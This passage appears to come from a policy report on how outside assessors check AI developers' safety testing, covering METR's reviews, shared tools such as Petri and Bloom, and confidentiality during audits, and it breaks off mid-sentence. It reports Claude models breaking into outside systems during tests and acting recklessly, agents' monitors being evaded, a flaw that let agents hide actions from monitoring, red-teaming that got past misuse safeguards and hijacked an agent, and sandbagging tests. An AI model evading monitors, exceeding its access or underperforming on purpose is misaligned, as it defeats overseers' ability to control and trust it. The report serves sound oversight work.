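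The public has only OpenAI's account of these facts, which reveal the most about how carefully it was testing. The assessors did not see the company's report before it came out and had no mandate to check it. The full investigation that METR outlined in July would also examine whether the company's remedies addressed the cause, and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The assessors did publish evidence missing from OpenAI's report. Forlini noted that the report contained neither the agents' instructions nor any of their real messages. The assessors printed many messages and described the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

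### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic lasted much longer, at 11 weeks, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). The study was separate from the embedded team's work and began well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing and interviews with researchers.

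METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the scores.

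Some of these findings depended on models that nobody outside the company could test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the assessors seem to have changed their minds because of the inside data. The public already had some indication of the speed-up, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 some six weeks earlier.

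The same access led METR to question one of Anthropic's safety judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an assessor finding a developer's assessment too lenient, but the disagreement is about how to interpret evidence. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the main study had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers can't easily judge who was right.

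### What a review of documents can miss

METR had reviewed Anthropic's confidential evidence before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from readers. Anthropic argued in that report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

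In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it judged several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also suspected that the model had troubling behaviours that nobody had detected. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

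In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January, two months before METR's review. This does not contradict METR's remark, which was about public use of the released model. But the reviewers could not have learned of the break-in from Anthropic's report, because the company did not yet know about it. With access to the raw transcripts, they might have found it.

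Trying to defeat a safeguard can also reveal more than reading about it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents found that monitors from six months earlier were extremely easy to get past. The researcher estimated a success rate of about 20% against a monitor running Opus 4.6. METR (2026) concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, because such a model would make several attempts, but that it would miss some individual attacks. The 20% figure is one person's rough estimate, but it is more useful than a company's statement that it monitors its agents. CNA reported that a similar pilot at OpenAI last summer also found flaws in that company's monitoring.

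### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

The January break-in was one of four in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests with an accidental internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

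The coming inquiry therefore helped uncover an incident before METR began investigating. Anthropic might have found those transcripts eventually, but having to assemble a complete set for an outsider gave its staff a reason to look. Counting only the problems that assessors find themselves misses this benefit.

Anthropic also acknowledges a clear case of under-testing. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained mixed signs of being real or simulated, and it has since added one. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic published this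 correction before METR had reported on its inquiry, so a developer with more time can sometimes correct itself without an assessor.

METR's terms for this inquiry are broader than those for its work on the Hugging Face break-in. The inquiry runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. METR could therefore investigate whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern, an investigation its agreement with OpenAI had ruled out. As of 4 December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

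### Would assessors have found as much from outside?

Most of the important evidence in these cases was in files, which a company could in principle send to an assessor elsewhere. The assessors at OpenAI even did much of their writing off-site. Being there helped them question nine researchers, some of whom explained how the company had assembled the data. It probably also meant they received more, since OpenAI would have been much more reluctant to send an unreleased model's raw reasoning to outside computers. On-site work may therefore be useful mainly because companies will show more to assessors who come to their offices.

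No study has compared on-site and remote assessment of the same model. A good comparison would give equally skilled teams the same checkpoint, question and working hours. It would have four groups, with both on-site and remote teams working with either full or limited records, to separate the effect of location from the effect of seeing more files. The developer would plant faults in its testing, much as one team did with the models in Taylor and colleagues' contest, and a referee would count the faults each team found, its false alarms and the staff hours it used.

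Such a study would need a lot of faults. Suppose on-site teams found 60% of them and remote teams 40%. With ten faults per group, the result would be six against four, which could easily be chance. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

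The true number would be higher because a team that finds one fault is more likely to find the next. Planted faults would also make interviews artificial, since staff would have to pretend they had made the mistakes. The study might therefore underestimate one of the main advantages of being on site.

A cheaper version would use a single team. It would first work remotely from documents and queries, give its conclusions to a referee, then go on site and record everything that changed. A second team that stayed remote for the same total time would show how much of the change came from having longer to think. METR could have run such a test this autumn, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report from the document alone (Jurkovic and colleagues) and another with extensive inside data. If separate METR teams had reviewed the same section, one in each way, the differences between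 their conclusions would have been the first direct evidence of what the extra access added.

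## How can a company share its testing tools?

A company can let an assessor use its testing tools on site or remotely. Apollo's team will use OpenAI's tools inside the company, whereas anyone can download some of Anthropic's for free. How a company shares its tools affects how much the assessor can check and how soon the test questions leak.

### What there is to share

| Tool | What it does | Does it close an elicitation gap? |
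|---|---|---|
| Harness | Gives the model tools, memory and a budget of steps | Yes, and often most of it |
| Prompts and task sets | Prompts instruct the model; tasks are the test itself | Better prompts do; more tasks widen the test but don't strengthen it |
| Grader | Scores the answers, often with a second AI model | No, though a bad grader can hide a success |
| Fine-tuning pipeline | Trains the model further on worked examples | Yes, including gaps that prompts can't close |
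| Version without refusals | Answers harmful requests | Yes, if refusals lowered the score |
| Transcript viewer | Helps people sort and read long test records | Only indirectly, by revealing that the model ran out of steps or lacked a tool |
| Automated auditing agent | Invents situations and plays the user, so that researchers can see how the model behaves | Yes for conduct, rarely for ability |

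In a test of ability, elicitation means getting the model's best performance, but in a test of conduct it means finding the situation in which the model behaves worst. An auditing agent can try thousands of situations, which makes it useful for testing conduct, but it won't improve the model's performance on a hacking test.

Sharing software alone may not be enough. Scores on UK AISI's simulated networks were still rising at the largest token budget tested, so an assessor who borrows a strong harness but can't pay for that much computing would underestimate what the model can do.

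### Publishing the tools

To publish a tool, a company removes anything that depends on its private systems, writes instructions, chooses a licence and puts the code online. Assessors can then read the code, change it and run it on any model they can access. They can also reproduce the company's published results on public models. But they can't tell from the code whether the company used the same version and prompts in its own tests.

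Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an auditing agent that anyone can download. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction", for example a scenario in which a wealth manager's files reveal that its AI adviser must soon push clients into risky investments. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the files and tools. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back a few steps and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript on 36 scales, and people read the most worrying transcripts in a viewer. Anthropic supplied 111 seed instructions and tried them on 14 models.

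Petri saves time, which matters to an assessor with a ten-day window. Anthropic's researchers had spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on models' written reasoning, and they recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic. Petri runs on Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, so developers benefit from assessors' tools too.

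Petri originally tested models in an environment that the auditor made up. An add-on called Dish instead runs the model inside a real harness, such as the coding agent Claude Code, with the harness's real instructions and tools. This should bring the test closer to the way people use the model. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, developed Dish with the UK AISI Red Team.

Publishing works best for conduct tests and ordinary harnesses, like the command-line version of Codex, which OpenAI publishes. It works less well for other tools, such as a model without refusals or a pipeline for training a model on weapons knowledge, because these would help attackers as much as assessors.

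### Handing them over under contract

A company can share its testing tools with a few assessors it trusts. Each assessor signs a confidentiality agreement, the two sides agree on who may use the tool and for what, and the company sends a copy and explains the settings. The assessor can then examine how the tool works and run it on other companies' models, which helps to show whether a low score comes from the model or from the tool. But the company might share a basic harness and keep a stronger one for itself, so the assessor should also ask for logs that show which harness the company's staff used.

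Few cases are well documented. The institute had access to Petri before its public release, but Anthropic does not describe the terms. OpenAI's elicitation guidance for assessors is a lighter alternative because it involves no software.

Contract terms can limit how useful a borrowed tool is later. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors. One excerpt treats anything an assessor creates by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor who improved a borrowed harness while testing such a model might therefore be unable to use the improvement at another company. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and a company could well claim that its harness is a trade secret.

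### Running them on the company's machines

A company can let assessors use its testing tools without giving them a copy of the code. It sets up accounts, loads the tools and the model, and lets the assessors run their tests on site or over a secure connection. They keep the results that the company clears. This suits unreleased models, and the assessors know which tests were run because they ran them. However, the company can watch their work, and they can't repeat a test after their access ends.

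OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a case close to this one, though it doesn't explain where each part of the system ran. From May 2025, the UK institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to model versions without some of the usual guardrails, prototypes of new safeguards, and internal policy guidance. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately, and built new configurations in response to what they found.

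The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including ways to get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across many requests, and its attempts triggered many warnings.

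Real attackers could not have read the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI would have banned their accounts, so a criminal would have found it harder to do what the institute did. The institute's successes are still good evidence that the safeguards had faults, and finding such faults was the main reason for lending the tools.

Outsiders can find serious faults with less help. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, it succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

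Sometimes the assessor tests the company's tool itself. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that one of METR's two assessments at OpenAI will examine whether the company's own systems can recognise dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of that assessment in mid-November.

### Having the company run the assessor's tests

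The assessor can also write the test and send it to the company, whose staff run it with their best tools and return the scores and transcripts. The assessor then grades the transcripts. This lets the assessor benefit from tools that the company won't let outsiders use. But it is also the option that lets the assessor verify the least, because they must trust that staff used the agreed model and harness, did not tune either on the assessor's questions, and returned every attempt.

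An assessor could rely less on trust by including tasks on which a public model's score is already known. If the company's setup gives that model a very different score, something about the test or how it is run has changed. Watching staff run the test would help more.

The closest real case is OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss. Outsiders reviewed the method, but OpenAI both designed and ran the test. The company hopes to use the same approach for other tests that outsiders lack the equipment to run. That is reasonable for large fine-tuning experiments, but less so for a set of cyberattack tasks that an assessor could run in a harness borrowed from the company.

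### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two AI companies each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models without handing over the tools. Each gave the other a model with some safety filters relaxed, and they published their results on the same day, 27 August. The exercise shows what happens when capable testers use tools built for a different model.

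In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They judged the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's testing harness, designed for Claude, passed tool requests as ordinary text instead of through OpenAI's dedicated function, and it didn't keep the models' reasoning between turns. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, usually by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with the interface it required.

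These faults mattered most in tests of ability. In one, a model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly doing something harmful. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own unsuitable harness. One of the best-equipped companies in the field thus acknowledged under-eliciting a competitor's models. Bowman and colleagues thought the tool errors made little difference to their findings on misuse and flattery.

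OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with requests disguised to get around a model's refusals, and both scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of this gap. The grader sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure because the model had not refused bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with Claude.

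Both companies also learned something from the other's choice of tests. Anthropic examined whether models would report wrongdoing to outsiders, which OpenAI did not usually prioritise. They disagreed somewhat on what to do next. OpenAI wanted more shared testing software, which it thought independent assessors could provide. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination between developers to remain a small part of their testing because it takes so much organising, and preferred to publish their tools.

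### Do shared tools share their faults?

The main objection to lending tools is that an assessor who uses them will miss whatever the developer missed. If a model has 100 problems, the developer's tests might miss 30, and an assessor with different tools might also miss 30. If the misses are independent, the chance that both sides miss a given problem is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they miss about nine. But if the assessor uses the same tools in the same way, both sides miss the same 30.

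Real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ measures how closely the two sides' misses go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical misses, the share that both miss is:

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

At ρ = 0.5, the developer and assessor miss about 20 of the same problems. Their misses are unlikely to be completely independent, because developers and assessors read the same research and may build on the same software. The misses are also unlikely to be identical, since two people with the same tool will try different things and read the transcripts differently.

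The 2025 tests provide some evidence that a developer's tools tend to miss the same failures the developer does. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses. Similarly, Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults. Test sets like these mostly contain failures their authors already knew about, so an assessor who borrows one will be slow to find new kinds.

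Graders may have a similar bias. When Anthropic used five different models as Petri's judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely about other companies' models. Anthropic calls the evidence of such bias slight. It averaged the scores of all five judges, and an assessor using a borrowed grader could also add other judges and average their scores.

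The obvious reply is that assessors should use both sets of tools. The table continues the invented example, with independent misses and 100 problems.

| What the assessor uses | Problems the assessor misses | Problems that both sides miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tools | 30 | 30 |
| The assessor's own tools | 30 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

The last column assumes that the developer reports everything it finds. If it hides its results, the public depends on the assessor's own findings. If the assessor's own tools miss 60 problems instead of 30, the assessor would find fewer problems alone than with the developer's tools, but the two sides together would miss only 18. Borrowed tools are therefore better for checking the developer's claims, and separate tools are better for finding what the developer overlooked. An assessor with both would miss 18 problems whether or not the developer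 hid its results.

Using both the developer's tools and their own takes time that assessors often lack. SecureBio could hardly have doubled its work on Astra in the few days it had. A faster compromise is to borrow the developer's harness and unrestricted model but write new tasks and use a different grader. The harness mainly determines how much of the model's ability the test brings out, and the tasks determine which abilities are tested. Assessors who have more time should run their own tests before seeing the developer's, so that the developer's choices don't influence theirs. If the assessor's harness then scores higher than the developer's on the same tasks, the developer has probably under-tested. If it scores lower, the comparison has kept the assessor from publishing a falsely reassuring number.

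### Leaked questions and upkeep

Test questions lose their value when models learn the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen when the questions end up in a model's training data or when the model finds them online during the test. Publishing a task set makes this more likely. If the company runs the assessor's questions itself, it sees them all and could train on them, even by accident. To limit this risk, an assessor could send the company half of the questions and keep the rest for a later model.

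OpenAI advises assessors to prefer private or new tasks and to check whether a model can already reproduce details of a task before solving it. A company can also publish a tool that writes the questions. Anthropic noted that evaluations take a long time to develop and may then leak or become too easy, and offered its Bloom tool as a partial answer. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios to measure how often and how severely a model shows it (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Its scores correlated strongly with the team's own labels. Leaked scenarios matter less if a tester can easily generate more, although a developer could still train a model on the tool's typical scenarios.

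Shared tools also need ongoing fixes. Petri's first version dated some simulated messages to 2024, which could reveal to a newer model that the situation wasn't real. Its simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its own role with that of the model it was testing in about 10% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from recognizing the test. The third version came out in May.

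That month Anthropic also gave the project to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this because people would find the results more credible if no AI developer controlled the tool. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, is now also responsible for the repairs, and it can keep making them only if someone keeps funding it. Some updates create work for assessors too. After METR moved its time-horizon tasks to Inspect, it had to test models again so that readers could tell a better model from a change in the software.

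### What a report should disclose about its tools

A score is hard to interpret if readers don't know which tools produced it. In guidance published on 29 May 2026, OpenAI recommended that outside assessors state the claim a test is meant to support and choose a harness that suits it. Assessors should use the strongest credible harness to show what a model can do, and the same tools or a fixed set of them to compare models. ARC Prize's standard harness was therefore suitable for comparing companies but not for finding Astra's limit. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack the expected kind of attacker could make.

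Besides the claim and the kind of task, OpenAI wants reports to include:

- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, meaning the number of steps, tokens and attempts, the time and the cost;
- how testers tried to elicit the model's full ability, and how closely the test matches the claim;
- how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and deliberate underperformance.

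Under these rules, the invented developer from earlier could not publish just "30 of 100". It would also have to describe the plain harness and its limits, and say that staff had not tried a stronger one. Readers would not learn that the model could score 60, but they would see that 30 was a poor estimate of the model's best possible score. OpenAI also wants reports to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out.

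OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If a model completes an attack in only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $100, an attacker who can retry freely would pay about $5,000 on average for each success, which many criminals could afford.

Checks on the result can matter as much as the budget, because someone who reads only the score can miss a good reason to doubt it. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it knew that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew this was an alignment test, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive.

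OpenAI's guidance for outside assessors is sensible, but it would do more good if it also applied to developers' own system cards. It doesn't cover how assessors should report tests of conduct, which are the subject of most of OpenAI's November agreements.

OpenAI hopes that formal standards will adopt these practices. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. Developers' experience is useful for this work, but they shouldn't make the final decision on what their own assessors must report.

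OpenAI makes its list of disclosures subject to security and confidentiality. A company can reveal that it allowed 100 million tokens without helping competitors much, but a full description of its best harness could help them a great deal.

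## What does a company need to keep secret, and can it do so during an audit?

Assessors ask for material that companies call confidential for different reasons. A developer's best harness is valuable to its competitors, a foreign intelligence service would want to steal some files, and some memos would only embarrass a manager. Some of these reasons justify tight limits on access, and others justify almost none.

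### What "confidential" covers

Companies have the strongest reason to keep model weights secret. These are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. Once the file is online, no court order can undo that. But assessors rarely need a copy, because the company can let them use its own machines to run the model and, if needed, read its activations or train a version of it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the team behind a recent trial knows of no company that has given an assessor a leading model's unprotected weights so that the assessor could keep its test questions private.

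Training methods are mainly a commercial secret. A competitor who learned how a company chose its data and designed its training rewards could skip many expensive experiments. Yet an assessor often needs the same information to find out why a model misbehaves. Even modest access gives something away. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. Assessors who work for several companies could also accidentally pass on know-how. These secrets lose value as competitors make the same discoveries, so a company has much less reason to hide last year's training run than this year's.

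Companies usually need to keep unreleased products secret only until launch. An assessor who sees a model two months before its release has to keep quiet for just those two months. If the company never plans to release the model, the secrecy has no such end date.

When a model without refusals explains how to grow a pathogen, the danger of that knowledge is a strong reason to limit who reads the transcript, but not to exclude a biosecurity specialist who already knows more than the model. Assessors also have dangerous information to protect, because their test questions may describe steps towards a weapon that the company's staff have no need to read.

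Users' data deserves strong protection because users never agreed to show their conversations to an assessor, and privacy law limits what the company may share. Protecting this data rarely hinders an assessor looking for under-testing, since most records of a company's tests contain none of it. An assessor studying misuse after release would need it, but the company could remove names or run the assessor's searches itself.

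Legal privilege protects confidential advice that a company gets from its lawyers. In the United States, showing that advice to an outsider can end the protection, and someone suing the company could then demand to see it. This is a good reason to have a narrow exclusion for such advice, like the one in METR's agreement with Anthropic. But a company that sent all its incident reports through its lawyers could claim privilege over an ordinary safety record. An assessor should therefore ask for the facts of each test in a document that the testing team wrote for its own use.

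Disclosing some information could move markets or breach competition law. An assessor who knew that a model had failed its safety tests could sell shares in the company or its suppliers before the news came out. An assessor with two clients could pass launch dates or prices from one to the other. A ban on trading and a rule against passing information between clients address most of these risks without hiding anything from the assessor. Competitors can still cooperate on security. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect rivals who copy their models by collecting the models' answers.

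The remaining secrets mostly protect the company's reputation. They include how many days staff spent on a test, which risks they dropped, who objected, and how badly an old model scored. These records would be of little use to competitors or attackers, but they are the ones that reveal under-testing. Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage from a model's worrying behaviour in their discussion of security risks, which makes it easy for a company to present embarrassment as a security problem. However, if an assessor finds a way past a safeguard, the record of it deserves protection until the company repairs the fault, because attackers could use it.

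### What trade-secret law allows

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's trade-secrets directive, both from 2016, use similar definitions. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not normally end the protection, because the agreement is one of those steps. If the assessor passes the secret on or uses it for another client, the company can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the use.

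Trade secret law doesn't forbid a company to show its own secrets to an assessor, so a company that refuses access on this ground does so by choice. The exception is a secret that belongs to someone else, such as a chip supplier whose contract restricts disclosure. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company can't waive these controls by contract.

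Trade-secret law does push companies towards caution. A company that let assessors copy files without labels, logs or an end date would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The law also explains why confidentiality under OpenAI's published contract terms ends after two years except for trade secrets. Without that exception, OpenAI might lose protection for a secret once the assessor's duty of confidentiality expired.

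Vague contracts are a risk for assessors too. The law allows people to discover a secret independently, but an assessor who once used a company's harness would struggle to prove that they came up with a similar one themselves, so some might avoid borrowing good tools. It would help to agree on a short list of what the company considers trade secrets before the work starts, and to include a clause allowing assessors to keep using their general skills.

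If an auditor leaks a secret, a lawsuit cannot make it secret again, and a small nonprofit could not pay for the loss of a leading model. Companies therefore want practical safeguards as well as a contract.

### Matching access to risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to set out what dangers each kind of access creates. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three online workshops between October and December 2025. The 39 experts who contributed included assessors, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The paper covers outside assessors of closed models, whose weights the company does not release, but not government regulators.

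The workshops produced seven security risks and one harmful outcome, weaponisation.

| Risk | What happens | Main safeguards that the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Sealed computing environments; a ban on exporting data; session logs; screening of staff; a duty to destroy data |
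| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns; a ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | None listed separately |
| Safety bypass | Someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning; time limits on attempts to break safeguards; an agreed way to report flaws |
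| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause real harm | Access according to clearance or task; vetting; a duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaks material by mistake | Secure handling environments; training; a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | An attacker gets hold of an assessor's login | Multifactor login; hardware keys; a security check on the assessor before access starts |
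| Lingering access | An account stays open after the work has ended | Logins that expire automatically; a checklist for closing the engagement |

The developer is responsible for all the technical measures. It shares responsibility with the assessor for nearly all the rest.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, a medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means the access helps only indirectly. A dash marks pairs the paper treats as not applicable.

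| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
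| Settings and hidden instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

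Changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, has four high ratings, twice as many as any other kind of access, so it's odd that the paper's list of safeguards has no entry for it. The advice to isolate fine-tuning covers part of the problem. A company could deal with most of the rest by giving the assessor a separate copy of the model on its own servers and deleting the copy afterwards, so that none of the assessor's changes could reach a customer.

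Test data and results, which matter most for detecting under-testing, are among the least risky items in the matrix. Their one high rating is for accidental exposure, a risk a company can reduce with a locked-down laptop or a reading room. The matrix has no row for staff interviews or internal messages, although these may be the sources a company is most nervous about.

The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker. They don't measure how likely an assessor is to leak information or attack the model, or how much risk comes from giving one more person access. Querying, for example, is rated high for safety bypass, but the public can already query a released model, so an assessor adds almost no risk. The high rating makes more sense for an unreleased version without refusals.

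The evidence behind the matrix is also thin. None of the paper's main examples is a leak by an assessor testing a closed model. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, whose complete weights appeared on a file-sharing network soon after Meta sent it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Other examples involve a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, and attackers who stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier to reach its customers' data. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. The matrix works well as a checklist for planning an assessment, but a company shouldn't cite a high rating as proof that access would be dangerous.

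### What the safeguards cost an assessment

Charnock and colleagues list physical measures that other industries use routinely, including escorts, rooms for reading documents on site and restrictions on outsiders' own devices. These are good at stopping someone from walking out with a file. They also slow assessors down and keep them from using familiar software, and staff may speak less frankly with an escort in the room. The developer has to find people to supervise the work and may have nobody who has done it before.

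Auditors can still make serious findings under strict conditions. The researchers from METR and Redwood who worked at OpenAI under escort last summer, using only its devices, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security limits and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Their access to internal code and technical staff probably mattered more than where their laptops were kept overnight.

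The harder problem with company devices is privacy. Brundage and colleagues want a test environment that prevents the developer from watching or influencing the tests, since a company that knows the questions can prepare for them. Security staff, however, want a record of everything the assessor does. Companies negotiating a merger face a similar conflict and use "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but have no part in decisions it could distort. An AI company could similarly give the assessors' logs to a small security team that has no role in training or testing models and opens the logs only if it suspects a leak.

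Vetting assessors takes time, which is most of a problem when the whole assessment lasts two weeks. Export controls may exclude good candidates because of their nationality. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses to stop assessors from using what they learn to compete with the developer. A narrow clause is fair, but a broad one could discourage the few specialists who move between assessment organisations and AI companies.

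**Tiered access** means giving assessors the least sensitive material first and more sensitive material only when they need it. In July, Apollo Research proposed three tiers for examining a training run, according to MINT Research. The assessor would first get only checkpoints to test, then training data and records of the model's attempts at its training tasks, and finally an account of how staff responded to warning signs during the run. Even the first tier carries some commercial risk, because the assessor needs large amounts of the models' raw reasoning, and thousands of transcripts might help a competitor train a model even though a single one would reveal little. Apollo suggests that the assessor work on the developer's machines, with a limit on how quickly data can leave them.

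A pilot could also look at an outdated run, or only at the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. An old run suits a company that worries about competitors, but it may reveal little about a model trained differently. Another drawback is that the tiers put the record of how staff responded to problems last, though it would be the best evidence of carelessness and may contain fewer technical secrets than the training data.

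Some companies might prefer to split an audit between several assessors so that no outsider sees everything. Brundage and colleagues mention this as an existing practice. It limits the damage from one leak, but each assessor may miss problems that are visible only when the findings are combined. At the invented developer that scored 30 with its plain harness, one assessor might read the log showing 20 steps per task while another examined the strong harness. Neither would necessarily learn that staff had left the strong harness unused. A lead assessor with access to both sets of findings would solve this, but one outsider would then know a great deal about the company.

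**Logging queries** costs the assessor little time and helps a company notice someone collecting answers to train an imitation. But the logs contain the assessor's questions. Companies may also limit the number of queries, and this can produce under-testing by itself. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An assessor allowed 50 attempts would see no success at all with a probability of

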